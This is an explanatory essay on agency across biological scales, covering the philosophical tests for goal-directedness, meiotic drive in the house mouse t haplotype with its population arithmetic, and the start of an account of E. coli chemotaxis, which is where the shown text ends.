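# Agency at Different Scales: Genes, Organisms, Institutions and Norms as Agents Without a Single Viewpoint

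## What it means to call something an agent

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being that has this capacity. This is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. Philosophers have usually explained action using the human case, in which a person acts when she does something intentionally, because of what she believes and wants. Biologists, economists and engineers use the word more freely, applying it to bacteria, insect colonies, firms and control systems, and some evolutionary biologists apply it to single genes. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from deliberate human action makes simpler forms of agency hard to describe in positive terms.

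In the Big Biology podcast interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes four uses of the word "agent". A minimal agent does something rather than having something happen to it. A rat does something in this sense when it presses a lever, but not when an experimenter pushes its paw. An intelligent agent, a term from artificial intelligence, senses its surroundings and changes its behavior depending on what it senses. A rational agent, as economists use the term, chooses consistently, whatever goes on inside it. An intentional agent acts to reach a goal it has in mind.

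Comparing genes with charities requires a definition loose enough to cover both. The broadest useful definition of an agent is a system whose behaviour observers can usefully explain by a goal it tends to achieve. Such a system does not need a mind, and whether it counts as an agent depends heavily on what makes an explanation useful.

### A chess player, a thermostat and a cactus

A chess player considers taking a knight, sees that she would lose a rook three moves later, and plays something else. A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when it has warmed up. A cactus's spines protect it from grazing animals. People describe all three in much the same way (she wants to keep her rook, the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, the cactus is defending itself), which conflates three properties that need not occur together.

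The thermostat has a tendency towards a result, since it keeps the room near the set temperature whatever the weather. The chess player has one too, but she also models alternatives, meaning that she represents two or more possible courses of action and compares their expected results before acting. The thermostat only compares the current reading with a fixed setting, and does not represent how the room would be if the boiler stayed off. The player also has an integrated viewpoint, which is a single standpoint within a system where its information and aims are weighed together. She weighs the position on the board, the time left on her clock and her willingness to settle for a draw in making one decision. A group could model alternatives without an integrated viewpoint. For example, four analysts might each score one option, and the firm might adopt the option with the highest score, without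 anyone having looked at all four.

The cactus has the least of the three, since nothing happens in the plant when a goat comes near. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, remarks that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because goals belong to activities and processes, and antlers are neither. Spines, like antlers, have a function but no goal. Biologists still find it natural to credit the whole plant with a goal. They treat the cactus as an agent whose goal is survival and the spines as its strategy, as Wilson's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* explains. This makes the cactus an as-if agent, meaning that it behaves as though it had a goal, with no claim that it represents one.

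Function and goal can differ even when a creature has both. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant, and experimenters can use lamps to confirm that the animals are responding to light. Okasha suggests that the habit probably spread because of an advantage that goes along with light, such as staying away from predators.

### Persistence and plasticity

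Without a test for goal-directedness, every outcome would count as a goal. Under the usual test, a system is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same result after disturbances (persistence) and by different routes or from different starting points (plasticity). The test goes back to Gerd Sommerhoff's work in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel's in the 1970s, and the biologist Daniel McShea has revived it.

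Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, illustrate both with a dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and it gets away from the pile whichever side it starts on. It steers by polarised light in the sky, and beetles fitted with head shields that hid the sky could no longer find their way off. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, points out that such evidence includes what an animal would have done in other circumstances. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left, but it would have turned right had the gazelle gone right, and this reveals its goal. One can test such claims by changing the circumstances and watching whether the behaviour changes to suit.

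A marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel added a condition to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, but Okasha finds the condition obscure and thinks no version of the approach has succeeded. He argues that behaviour alone rarely settles which of several results is the goal, and that some goals cannot be reached, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up. Babcock and McShea instead accept cases like the marble as goal-directed. On their view, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed but not an agent, because gravity directs it from outside, whereas a bacterium controls its own flagellum, the filament that propels it.

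The two positions disagree about the marble but agree on the more important point that persistence and plasticity are not enough to identify agents. When a system has these properties, it is worth trying to describe it in terms of goals, but that description may not add anything.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, its opponent would use the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent would ignore the hardware and follow the program, assuming that it runs as written. From the intentional stance, the opponent would work out the best move, given the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and expect that move. By 1971 the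 best programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player had little choice but to treat the machine as a rational opponent.

The intentional stance works where there is reason to expect good design, and Dennett thought we can expect it from natural selection as well as from programmers. Explorers on a strange planet could work out what its inhabitants need and what dangers they face, and use this to predict much of their behavior without knowing anything about how they work inside.

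One worry is that this makes everything an agent. Dennett (1981) raises it against his own view in *True Believers*, using the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett answers that we could already predict that without them. Robert Nozick had raised a harder objection. Martians who could predict human beings from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so perhaps our agency only reflects the limits of our observers. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss something. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he dials to order 500 shares, and still not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Anyone can choose whether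 to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is an objective matter.

Dennett included the thermostat among the systems he was describing, as a degenerate case. Its mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it concerns heat. A reply to him, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a more precise account of what the thermostat lacks. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so only the goal groups them. A thermostat has one mechanism, and someone who understands it learns almost nothing more from being told the goal.

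Describing a system as having a goal can predict its behaviour well but mislead about its internal workings. *Portia* spiders hunt by taking long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way, and they seem to scan the ground first as if choosing a route. Okasha reports experiments that found no planning. The spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, and applying this rule moment by moment produces an efficient path. Its behaviour shows persistence and plasticity, but it does not model alternatives. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) would reserve human-like agency for systems that model what would follow from actions they might take. This sense of agency is much narrower than the broad one, and many disputes about whether some creature or group "really" is an agent depend on which sense the speakers have in mind.

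### Four conditions on the system itself

Dennett's test concerns an observer's success, but other philosophers want a criterion that a system meets or fails regardless of who is looking. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposed three conditions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) splits the last of these in two, making four: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own action, has a goal or norm, and adjusts to circumstances in the light of that goal. The 2025 paper argues that all such conditions depend on an observer's choice of frame.

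The original paper defines agency mostly by ruling out cases. Gas in a container has no boundary of its own, because the container holds it together. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis has a boundary but is not the source of what happens. Neither is a kitten whose mother warms it, because the mother does the work of meeting the kitten's need. A diver and a person who slips off the same cliff fall in almost the same way, but the dive is an action because the diver first made a short sequence of muscle movements that changed the conditions governing everything that followed. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's own body, but they are not governed by any norm of hers. A bacterium swimming towards food meets every condition, since it alters its own movement in ways that help to keep it alive.

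Barandiaran and colleagues then give a definition meant to explain why these conditions go together. An agent is a network of processes, each of which would run down without the others, that adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going. The norm must come from the system itself. A thermostat meets this requirement poorly because its owner chooses the temperature, and Fulda calls such goals derivative for that reason.

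The definition sets strict requirements for norms but allows many kinds of underlying process. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and one body may contain several such networks at different scales. According to a footnote, a central controller must not do the regulating, because a part that governed the rest by its own fixed rule would act on the system like an outside constraint. If that is right, the absence of an integrated viewpoint does not count against agency.

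### Selection and feedback

Two processes can produce goal-like behaviour with no foresight anywhere. Feedback is a loop in which the results of a system's behaviour alter its later behaviour. In negative feedback the alteration reduces a deviation. When body temperature climbs in a fever, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, triggers cooling: blood vessels near the skin widen, sweat evaporates, and the temperature comes down, which in turn removes the trigger. The comparison takes place inside the system, now, between its present state and some reference value. (Feedback can also amplify a change, and then it drives a system away from where it was.)

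Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants last longer or leave more copies than others. Suppose that one cactus in a hundred has spines, offspring resemble their parents, and spiny plants leave 5 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of spiny to spineless plants starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation. After *n* generations it is 1.05ⁿ/99, which passes 1 at about the ninety-fifth generation. Spiny plants are then the majority, although no plant has compared the two kinds. They were compared only in the sense that spineless plants were eaten more often.

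Selection can produce a feedback loop. Some ancestors of today's mammals regulated their body temperature slightly better than others and left more descendants. The resulting loop works within minutes, without further selection, and within limits it also works in situations that no ancestor met. Selection also produced the cactus spine, which has no such loop, while an engineer designed the thermostat's loop with foresight. A thing's goal-like behaviour therefore does not by itself reveal its origin.

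### The products of selection and selection itself

Biologists have long been uneasy about teleology, or explanation by purposes, because it was associated with a divine plan or with causes that work backwards from the future. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for a kind of goal-directedness that biologists could accept. Organisms and their parts behave in goal-directed ways because they evolved to, although evolution itself has no goal. Ernst Mayr, who took up the term, held that a migrating bird acts purposefully because of a program in its genes. The program exists before the journey starts, so no future event has to cause the bird's behavior. Okasha thinks the program is at best a metaphor, given how much the activity of genes depends on circumstances, but he still distinguishes the goal-directed behavior that evolution produces from the process of evolution itself.

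Okasha draws the same distinction for what he calls agential thinking, which means describing evolution in terms of aims and beliefs. Biologists sometimes describe the products of selection this way, as when they say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. This is a short way to explain why the behaviour evolved, and it does not require believing that the rat reasons like this. Okasha defends such descriptions provided that the creature's traits serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

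Okasha thinks it is riskier to apply this vocabulary to natural selection itself. Darwin wrote of selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, and excused this as metaphor. Okasha considers that excuse too easy, because selection has no foresight and talk of scrutiny encourages people to take its simplest form as typical. In that form, the environment stays fixed, a variant's success does not depend on how common it is, the best variant takes over, and average fitness rises to a peak. Those assumptions almost never hold in nature. When they fail, a variant that benefits at its neighbours' expense can spread while the population as a whole does worse, and someone who pictures selection as an agent seeking improvement will not expect that.

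Some philosophers and biologists go further than Okasha and hold that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. *Biological agency*, a recent critique, argues that this view is theoretically unsound and that current biology does not support it. The broad definition of an agent does not include this claim, so a fever can be explained both by a goal and by the action of blood vessels.

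### Agency at a level

Scale-relative agency is the view that whether there is an agent, and what it aims at, depends on the level at which one describes a system. A level is the size of the unit being described, such as a gene, cell, body, colony or organisation. For example, while a chess player thinks about her rook, white blood cells called neutrophils are chasing bacteria through her tissues, and the bacteria are moving away from them. A description at the level of the person includes one agent aiming at checkmate, while a description at the level of the cell includes many small pursuits unrelated to chess.

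The view would be uninformative if it let us attribute goals at any level we liked, since we can attribute a goal even to a lectern. In his review of Okasha, Wilson suggests that moving talk of goals down to genes or up to groups should be necessary for understanding the case, not merely possible. To judge whether it is necessary, we have to know what produces the behaviour. For a gene, a swarm or a court, we can ask what varies, what is compared, where the comparison takes place and what persists.

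| | What varies | What is compared | Where | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | Candidate moves | The positions they would lead to | In her thinking, before she moves | The aim of winning, through changes of plan |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | The present reading and the setting | At the switch | A temperature near the setting |
| Cactus | Inherited differences in spines | Numbers of surviving offspring | Across a population, over generations | The inherited tendency to grow spines |

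Unlike the other two rows, the last one is odd. The spines protect each cactus, but each cactus dies, so what persists because of the spines is something else, at a different level.

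## A gene that spreads while harming mice

When a cactus dies, copies of the genes that gave it spines survive in its offspring. Those genes lasted because they helped the plants that carried them, and most genes last for the same reason. The *t* haplotype of the house mouse is an exception. Mice that inherit two copies of it die in the womb or, with some combinations, grow into sterile males. Yet biologists think the haplotype has existed for 1.5 to 2 million years (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011, *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*).

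A haplotype is a set of gene variants that lie on one chromosome and pass to offspring together. The *t* haplotype takes up about a third of chromosome 17 and includes many genes. Calling it "a gene" is a simplification that biologists also make when they model its spread, because mice inherit it as a single block. Mice have two copies of chromosome 17, one from each parent, and a carrier has one *t* copy and one ordinary copy.

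### How a male passes *t* to 90 per cent of his offspring

Sperm and eggs form by meiosis, a cell division that gives each of them one chromosome from every pair. Each chromosome of a pair normally has an even chance of reaching any given offspring. Female carriers of *t* pass it to half their young, but male carriers pass it to about 90 per cent, and in some strains up to 99 per cent. Biologists call this kind of bias meiotic drive.

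A male carrier makes *t* sperm and ordinary sperm in equal numbers, so the bias must come from what happens to the sperm. Several genes within *t*, called distorters, disrupt the signals that control an enzyme involved in sperm movement. The enzyme becomes overactive and impairs all of the male's sperm, including those that carry *t*. Another gene within *t*, the responder, makes an altered form of the enzyme, which counteracts the damage. *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* (Charron, Willert and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a rescue that only *t* sperm receive. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distorters are active before meiosis has separated the two chromosomes, so their products can affect every sperm, while the responder's product stays inside the sperm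 that carry the responder.

*Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of such cases in mammals, reports that ordinary sperm from a carrier thrash vigorously but make little headway. For *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa*, researchers used a fine pipette to pick out more than 100 good swimmers and more than 100 poor ones from carriers' sperm, and tested each one's DNA. The good swimmers carried *t* more often than the poor ones.

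A distorter that became separated from the responder would damage the sperm that carried it. This rarely happens, because five stretches of the *t* chromosome are inverted relative to the ordinary one, which keeps the two chromosomes from exchanging pieces there. The inversions also keep harmful mutations linked to the distorters and responder. Most versions of *t* include a recessive lethal mutation, which has no effect in a single copy but kills an embryo that has two. An embryo with two different versions of *t*, carrying different lethal mutations, can survive, but a male will be sterile. Charron and colleagues attribute the sterility to the double dose of distorters, which is more than the responder can counteract.

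### The arithmetic of the spread

*Male Segregation Ratio Advantage as a Factor in Maintaining Lethal Alleles* (Bruck, 1957) presents an early model of how far such a gene should spread. The model assumes a very large, randomly mating population where carriers are as healthy as other mice and embryos with two copies always die.

Let *H* be the share of adults that are carriers and *k* the share of a male carrier's offspring that receive *t* from him. A random egg carries *t* with probability *H*/2, and a random successful sperm carries it with probability *kH*. Both carry it with probability *kH*²/2, and those embryos die. Exactly one of them carries it with probability (*H*/2)(1 − *kH*) + *kH*(1 − *H*/2), which simplifies to (*k* + ½)*H* − *kH*². Dividing by the share of embryos that survive gives the next generation's share of carriers:

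*H*′ = [(*k* + ½)*H* − *kH*²] / [1 − *kH*²/2]

The share of adults carrying *t* stops changing when *H*′ equals *H*, which happens at *H* = 1 − √((1 − *k*)/*k*). For *k* = 0.9 the square root is one third, so two thirds of adults carry *t*, and 0.9 × (2/3)² / 2, or 20 per cent, of embryos die. Starting from one carrier in a hundred adults, the share changes as follows.

| Generation | Adults carrying *t* | Their embryos that die |
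|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 45% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 60% | 16.4% |
| Final level | 67% | 20% |

In the formula, the spread of *t* depends only on the present share of carriers and a fixed rate of transmission, not on what will happen later. While *t* is rare, carriers almost always mate with non-carriers, hardly any embryos receive two copies, and the share of carriers grows by nearly 40 per cent a generation (the male's transmission rate of 0.9 minus the fair rate of 0.5). Deaths increase with the square of *H*, so they become common only after *t* has spread. The spread stops when two thirds of adults are carriers, because the copies lost in dying embryos then cancel the copies gained through sperm. A stronger driver does more damage. At *k* = 0.99, about 90 per cent of adults would be carriers and 40 per cent of embryos would die.

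The final level of two thirds is stable. If 90 per cent of adults became carriers while *k* was 0.9, the share would drop to 84 per cent in the next generation and 79 per cent in the one after. The population therefore returns to the same level after a disturbance and reaches it from different starting points. But nothing in the population aims for that level, and a *t* copy does the same thing in a male's sperm however many other mice carry it.

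Selection does not even reliably favour better versions of *t*. *Competition at the Mouse t Complex* calculates that a new version can spread even if it biases transmission less strongly and is worse for the mouse, provided that it harms only mice with two copies of it. While the new version is rare, few mice inherit two copies, so it avoids most of the deaths that limit the common version.

### Why wild mice carry less *t* than the model predicts

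Presgraves and colleagues report that between zero and about 30 per cent of mice in natural populations are carriers. Biologists have tried for decades to explain why this is lower than the predicted two thirds. The model does not seem to be wrong about the lethal effect. It implies that 45 per cent of embryos die when two carriers mate, and *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that litters from such matings fell from seven pups to four, a loss of about 40 per cent.

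Manser and colleagues reviewed the other explanations in 2011. If mice live in small, isolated groups, chance and inbreeding reduce the number of carriers, but biologists disagree about whether real populations are divided enough. Carriers might be less healthy than other mice, but some studies found them more likely to survive and others found them less likely. In a barn near Zurich that the team monitored, female carriers lived longer than non-carriers. Female carriers given a choice of smells in a Y-shaped maze spent more time near the scent of non-carrier males, but this does not show that they would choose those males as mates. Genes elsewhere in the genome could suppress the drive, as they do in some other species, but such suppressors seem to be rare in wild house mice.

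The best-supported explanation is that females often mate with several males, and the sperm damage that gives *t* its advantage within one male is a disadvantage in competition with other males' sperm. In the 2011 model, the fraction of working sperm in a male with drive strength *k* is 1/(2*k*), or 56 per cent when *k* is 0.9. If each working sperm had an equal chance, he would father 36 per cent of the young when competing with a male who had a full supply. The figure in laboratory trials was about 11 per cent, so the *t* sperm must be in poor condition too, which fits with their being only partly rescued from the damage.

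Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, tested this in the Zurich barn. Of 682 litters, 47 per cent had more than one father, and the team estimated that females had mated with more than one male in 61 per cent of cases. The laboratory estimate for sperm competition implies that *t* should die out when that rate exceeds 58 per cent. Four of the barn's 12 founders carried *t*, but only 11.8 per cent of the newborns over four and a half years did, and that share was falling. The margin of error on the 58 per cent threshold runs from 52 to 74 per cent, so the evidence for a steep decline is stronger than the evidence for eventual extinction. The field evidence also comes from one crowded barn, and crowding was associated with more multiple mating.

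### The gene's-eye view

Before the 1960s, many biologists explained animal behaviour by the good of the species. Gardner recounts in *The strategic revolution* that Vero Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that birds limit their breeding so that their population does not exhaust its food. George Williams replied in 1966 that individuals that limit their breeding leave fewer offspring than those that do not, so selection will remove this restraint even if it benefits the population. Adaptations should therefore serve individuals. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins went one level below the individual, describing genes as the agents and organisms as machines that genes build to transmit copies of themselves.

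Dawkins had two main reasons. One was that bodies last a short time, while a gene can last indefinitely through its copies. The other was his assumption that selection favours selfishness, so that when an animal makes a sacrifice, something else must gain from it. Gardner, who became an evolutionary biologist because of the book, finds neither reason persuasive. He argues that the design biologists want to explain is visible in whole organisms living now, and that there is no reason why selfishness should be more fundamental than altruism. He is also disappointed that the book made so little of conflict within the genome. Dawkins held that the gene's view and the individual's view would always yield the same predictions, but in the case of meiotic drive their predictions differ.

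### Why fair meiosis usually aligns a body's genes

Without the drive, meiosis would be fair in males as well, and the mutation would reach only half of a carrier's sperm. In the model, *k* would then be ½ and the formula would reduce to *H*′ = *H*/(1 + *H*/2), which falls in every generation. Carriers would decline from two thirds of adults to one tenth in 17 generations, although the mutation would be no more lethal than before.

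Under fair meiosis, a gene reaches half of its carrier's offspring whatever its effects. It can leave more copies than its alternative only if its carrier, or relatives who share it, produce more surviving young. Almost every gene in the body therefore benefits from the same results. *Selfish migrants*, a study of *t* and dispersal, describes this as an alignment of interests between an organism and its genome.

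The standard measure of what these genes jointly promote is inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts the effect of an animal's behaviour on its own number of offspring, plus the effect on each relative's number of offspring multiplied by how closely the two are related. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sister, related to it by ½, can raise three more loses 1 and gains 3 × ½, for a net gain of 0.5.

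In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) gave a mathematical argument for the common belief that organisms behave as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. He showed that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of higher inclusive fitness, and that if no possible mutation could spread, every individual is already acting in the way that maximises it. The result holds only under demanding conditions: the effects of helping must add up, an action must depend only on the animal that performs it, the action's payoff must not depend on how common it is, and all individuals must on average face the same problems.

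It also applies separately to each set of genes that share a pattern of inheritance and the same degrees of relatedness. A man's ordinary chromosomes benefit equally from his sons and daughters, his X chromosome only from daughters, and his Y chromosome only from sons. His mitochondria benefit from neither, because children inherit mitochondria from their mothers. Grafen likens these sets to parties in a "parliament of genes", a phrase he takes from Egbert Leigh, and expects the largest to prevail because it has the most genes for building complex organs or blocking the others. The *t* haplotype is a small set with its own pattern of inheritance. The apparent shortage of suppressors in wild mice is therefore surprising, since the rest of the genome would gain from stopping the drive.

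Okasha's condition of unity of purpose draws on the same idea. It requires that all of an organism's traits evolved because they serve one overall goal. He thinks biologists should treat the organism as the agent when this condition holds, but have a reason to treat its genes as agents when it fails. Wilson gives Okasha's example of plants whose mitochondrial genes prevent them from making pollen. Mitochondria pass through seeds and not through pollen, so male sterility makes sense as a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Even then, genes are agents only in a thin sense. Okasha grants that they neither pursue goals through varied behaviour nor adjust to circumstances. An ordinary gene would also fail a relocation test, because it would not find another way to the same result in new surroundings. The case for treating *t* as an as-if agent rests entirely on features that look designed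 to spread it, such as the pairing of distorters with a responder.

### Genes as maximising agents

In *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, Gardner and Welch worked out what it would mean to say that a gene is trying to maximise something. They begin with gene positions, the places in a population where a piece of DNA can sit. Two animals with three cells each, and two copies of each of four genes per cell, have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 positions. The agent is the piece of DNA at one position. Its strategy is the effect it produces, and its fitness, *W*, is the number of positions its copies fill in the next generation. A strategy *p*\* is optimal if *W*(*p*\*) ≥ *W*(*p*) for every available strategy *p*.

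Gardner and Welch then prove that statements about optimal genes correspond to statements about gene frequencies. If every gene is behaving optimally, selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no new variant can spread. If all the genes fall equally short of optimal, selection still doesn't change gene frequencies, but a better variant would spread if one arose. If some genes do better than others, selection changes the average of any genetic score *g* by cov(*w*, *g*), the covariance between that score and relative fitness *w*, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If *t* is scored as 1 and the ordinary version as 0, this covariance is the change in the frequency of *t*. Gardner and Welch also prove the converse, that if selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no new variant could spread, all the genes are optimal.

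Meiotic drive counts as selection under this way of counting, since a rare *t* copy leaves about 1.4 copies for every one an average gene leaves. Researchers who measure the fitness of whole organisms usually classify the same gain as biased transmission, because drive does not increase the male's number of offspring.

When genes affect one another's success, a gene maximises its inclusive fitness, so selection can favour a gene that gives up some of its own copying to help related copies. Gardner and Welch conclude that the theory of the selfish gene is misnamed. Their agent is a piece of DNA, whereas Dawkins meant all the copies of a variant taken together. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends this choice with the conflict between genes from an animal's mother and genes from its father. A gene from the mother has an even chance of being present in a half-sibling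 on the mother's side, while a gene from the father has none. The agent in this conflict has to be a particular piece of DNA, because a variant spread across many bodies does not come from one parent or the other.

Gardner and Welch set out the limits of their theory. It defines an optimum without implying that genes reach it, leaves out mutation and chance, and counts only additive effects. It also requires that the gene alone control its strategy, which rules out most visible traits because many genes and the environment shape them. The *t* haplotype meets this requirement only roughly. When Charron and colleagues disabled one gene on the ordinary chromosome opposite a partial *t*, transmission of that *t* fell from 78 to 57 per cent. The strength of the drive thus depends partly on DNA outside *t*, although the proteins that *t* encodes could still count as its strategy.

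### Fire ants and degrees of unity

Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle which level to describe. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason were enough to destroy that unity, hardly any organism would be an agent, since conflicts within the genome are widespread. If an agent can have some conflicting purposes, as Wilson thinks it must be able to, then such conflict doesn't force anyone to describe genes instead of the organism. People have conflicting motives and still count as agents. One could even say that the plant tolerates the mitochondrial genes that stop its pollen.

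Wilson's main example is the red fire ant. Workers with two different variants of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that have two copies of one variant, probably recognising them by smell. Queens with two copies of the other variant do not survive anyway. Biologists call *Gp-9* a greenbeard gene, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them treat others according to whether they have one. Wilson points out that whole ants detect and kill the queens, so although one variant may seem to have the goal of eliminating its competitor, he asks why the ant should not be the agent.

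Grafen's analysis of greenbeards suggests a way to decide whether to treat the animal or the gene as the agent. Two unrelated animals that share a green beard are certain to share the greenbeard gene, but the rest of their genomes are no more alike than those of strangers, so helping each other benefits one small region of DNA and almost nothing else. For the ants, if a worker's other genes also gain from the killings, the ant can serve as the agent. Otherwise, the behaviour is hard to explain without the gene. The *t* haplotype is a clearer case than *Gp-9*. In the Zurich barn, male carriers without rivals had about as many young as other males, so the reproductive success of the mice cannot explain why *t* would ever spread.

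Degrees of unity also matter because much drive is hidden. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* can disable sperm carrying a Y, so that more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are female. Biologists rarely see this happen because another gene, *Nmy*, suppresses it. Presgraves and colleagues expect that drive is more common than biologists have thought, since it is easy to miss when it is weak, suppressed or already present in the whole population. A male with both genes has a normal ratio of sons to daughters and looks unified, although part of his genome evolved to bias inheritance and another part evolved to prevent that.

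*The Paradox of the Organism* (Harvard University Press, 2025), a collection edited by the biologists J. Arvid Ågren and Manus Patten, is about how organisms hold together despite such parts. One possibility discussed in it is that an organism is less like an agent than like an ecosystem whose components are in a permanent arms race. Patten and Ågren had earlier defended a more moderate position with Schenkel in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (2023). They argue that the organism can remain the main fitness-maximising agent because selfish elements are limited by their own methods, by what they have in common with the organism, and by the organism's mechanisms for controlling them. The mouse evidence supports the first of these limits most strongly, since *t* is held back largely by the damage it does to sperm. Patten and colleagues also call for ways to measure internal conflict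 and unity, which Wilson's objection makes necessary.

### The charge of Darwinian paranoia

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made a more basic complaint in 2009, when he accused biologists who describe genes as agents of showing "Darwinian paranoia", a habit of seeing schemes and hidden agendas behind whatever evolution produces. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given neither good examples nor a sustained argument. Veit (2021), who reports this reply in *Agential thinking*, still agrees that the dangers deserve more attention than they have had. A contributor to the 2025 collection likewise treats "conflict" between levels as a metaphor, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Paradox of the Organism*.

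The model of *t* gives Godfrey-Smith some support, because it predicts the spread, the final level and the deaths from two numbers, without using the idea of a goal. Gardner defends the idea of an agent by arguing that scientists should judge it by the hypotheses it helps them find, as they do with other useful fictions such as perfectly straight lines. He argues that people are good at reasoning about what someone with a given aim would do, and that they notice possibilities this way that they would miss in a set of equations.

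One prediction of this kind about *t* has worked and another has not. If *t* does badly where females mate with many males, a *t* that made its carriers more likely to leave crowded places would do better. Runge and Lindholm looked for this in the Zurich barn and found that carriers emigrated more often. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* describes later tests that support the link.

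The other prediction concerned females, who could protect their litters from *t* by mating with several males. The 2011 study presented this as a possible "counterstrategy". When Manser and colleagues tested the idea in 2020, they found almost no inherited variation in multiple mating, no sign that selection favoured it, and no higher rate of it among female carriers, who had the most to gain. Carriers were so scarce that only about 1 per cent of matings would have involved two of them, so the study could have missed a small effect. On present evidence, though, females in the barn mated with several males mainly when more males were around.

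## A bacterium that finds food by comparing now with a few seconds ago

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut and in soil, changes its behaviour from one second to the next, whereas the *t* haplotype works the same way in every male that carries it, whatever is happening around the mouse. The bacterium tends to end up where there is more food. Biologists call its movement in response to chemicals chemotaxis. They have identified most of the molecules involved, so they can trace the behaviour from the chemicals outside the cell to the motors that move it.

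### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres long and has five to eight flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run" that lasts about a second. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. The next run starts in a random direction.

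The cell cannot steer towards food. Segall (1985) explains in *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation* that runs that happen to carry it towards more of an attractant last longer than usual, while runs in the other direction do not. If runs in the right direction lasted 1.5 seconds and runs in the wrong direction 1 second, a cell swimming back and forth along a line at 30 micrometres a second would gain 15 micrometres with each pair of runs.

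### How biologists found the comparison over time

To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. Its small size makes it hard to do this by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that even in a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the two ends differ by only 1 part in 10,000. At low concentrations there would be about 60 molecules near each end at any moment, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 8.

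They therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They used *Salmonella*, which swims in much the same way as *E. coli*, and in a fifth of a second mixed the cells with a solution containing a different amount of serine, an amino acid that attracts them. By the time they looked through the microscope, the serine was evenly spread, so a cell comparing its two ends would have found no difference. Yet after a rise from 0 to 0.76 millimolar the cells swam unusually smoothly, and after some rises they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. After a drop from 1 to 0.24 millimolar they tumbled repeatedly and recovered in about 12 seconds. Cells mixed without a change in serine swam normally. Two observers who did not know which change they were watching each identified all 15 cases correctly.

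Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison goes in *E. coli*. They tethered each cell by one flagellum, so its motor turned the whole cell and they could see when it changed direction. The cell gave positive weight to the concentration over the past second and negative weight to the concentration over the three seconds before that, and responded to the difference. Mutants without the two enzymes that add and remove methyl groups (small chemical tags) on the receptors reacted to the past second but did not make this comparison.

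### From the receptor to the motor and back

The receptors sit in the cell's membrane, attached to an enzyme called CheA. A receptor complex switches between an active and an inactive state. While it is active, CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. An attractant that binds to the receptor makes the active state less likely, so when the attractant's concentration rises, there is less activated CheY and the cell keeps running. This takes about 0.2 seconds.

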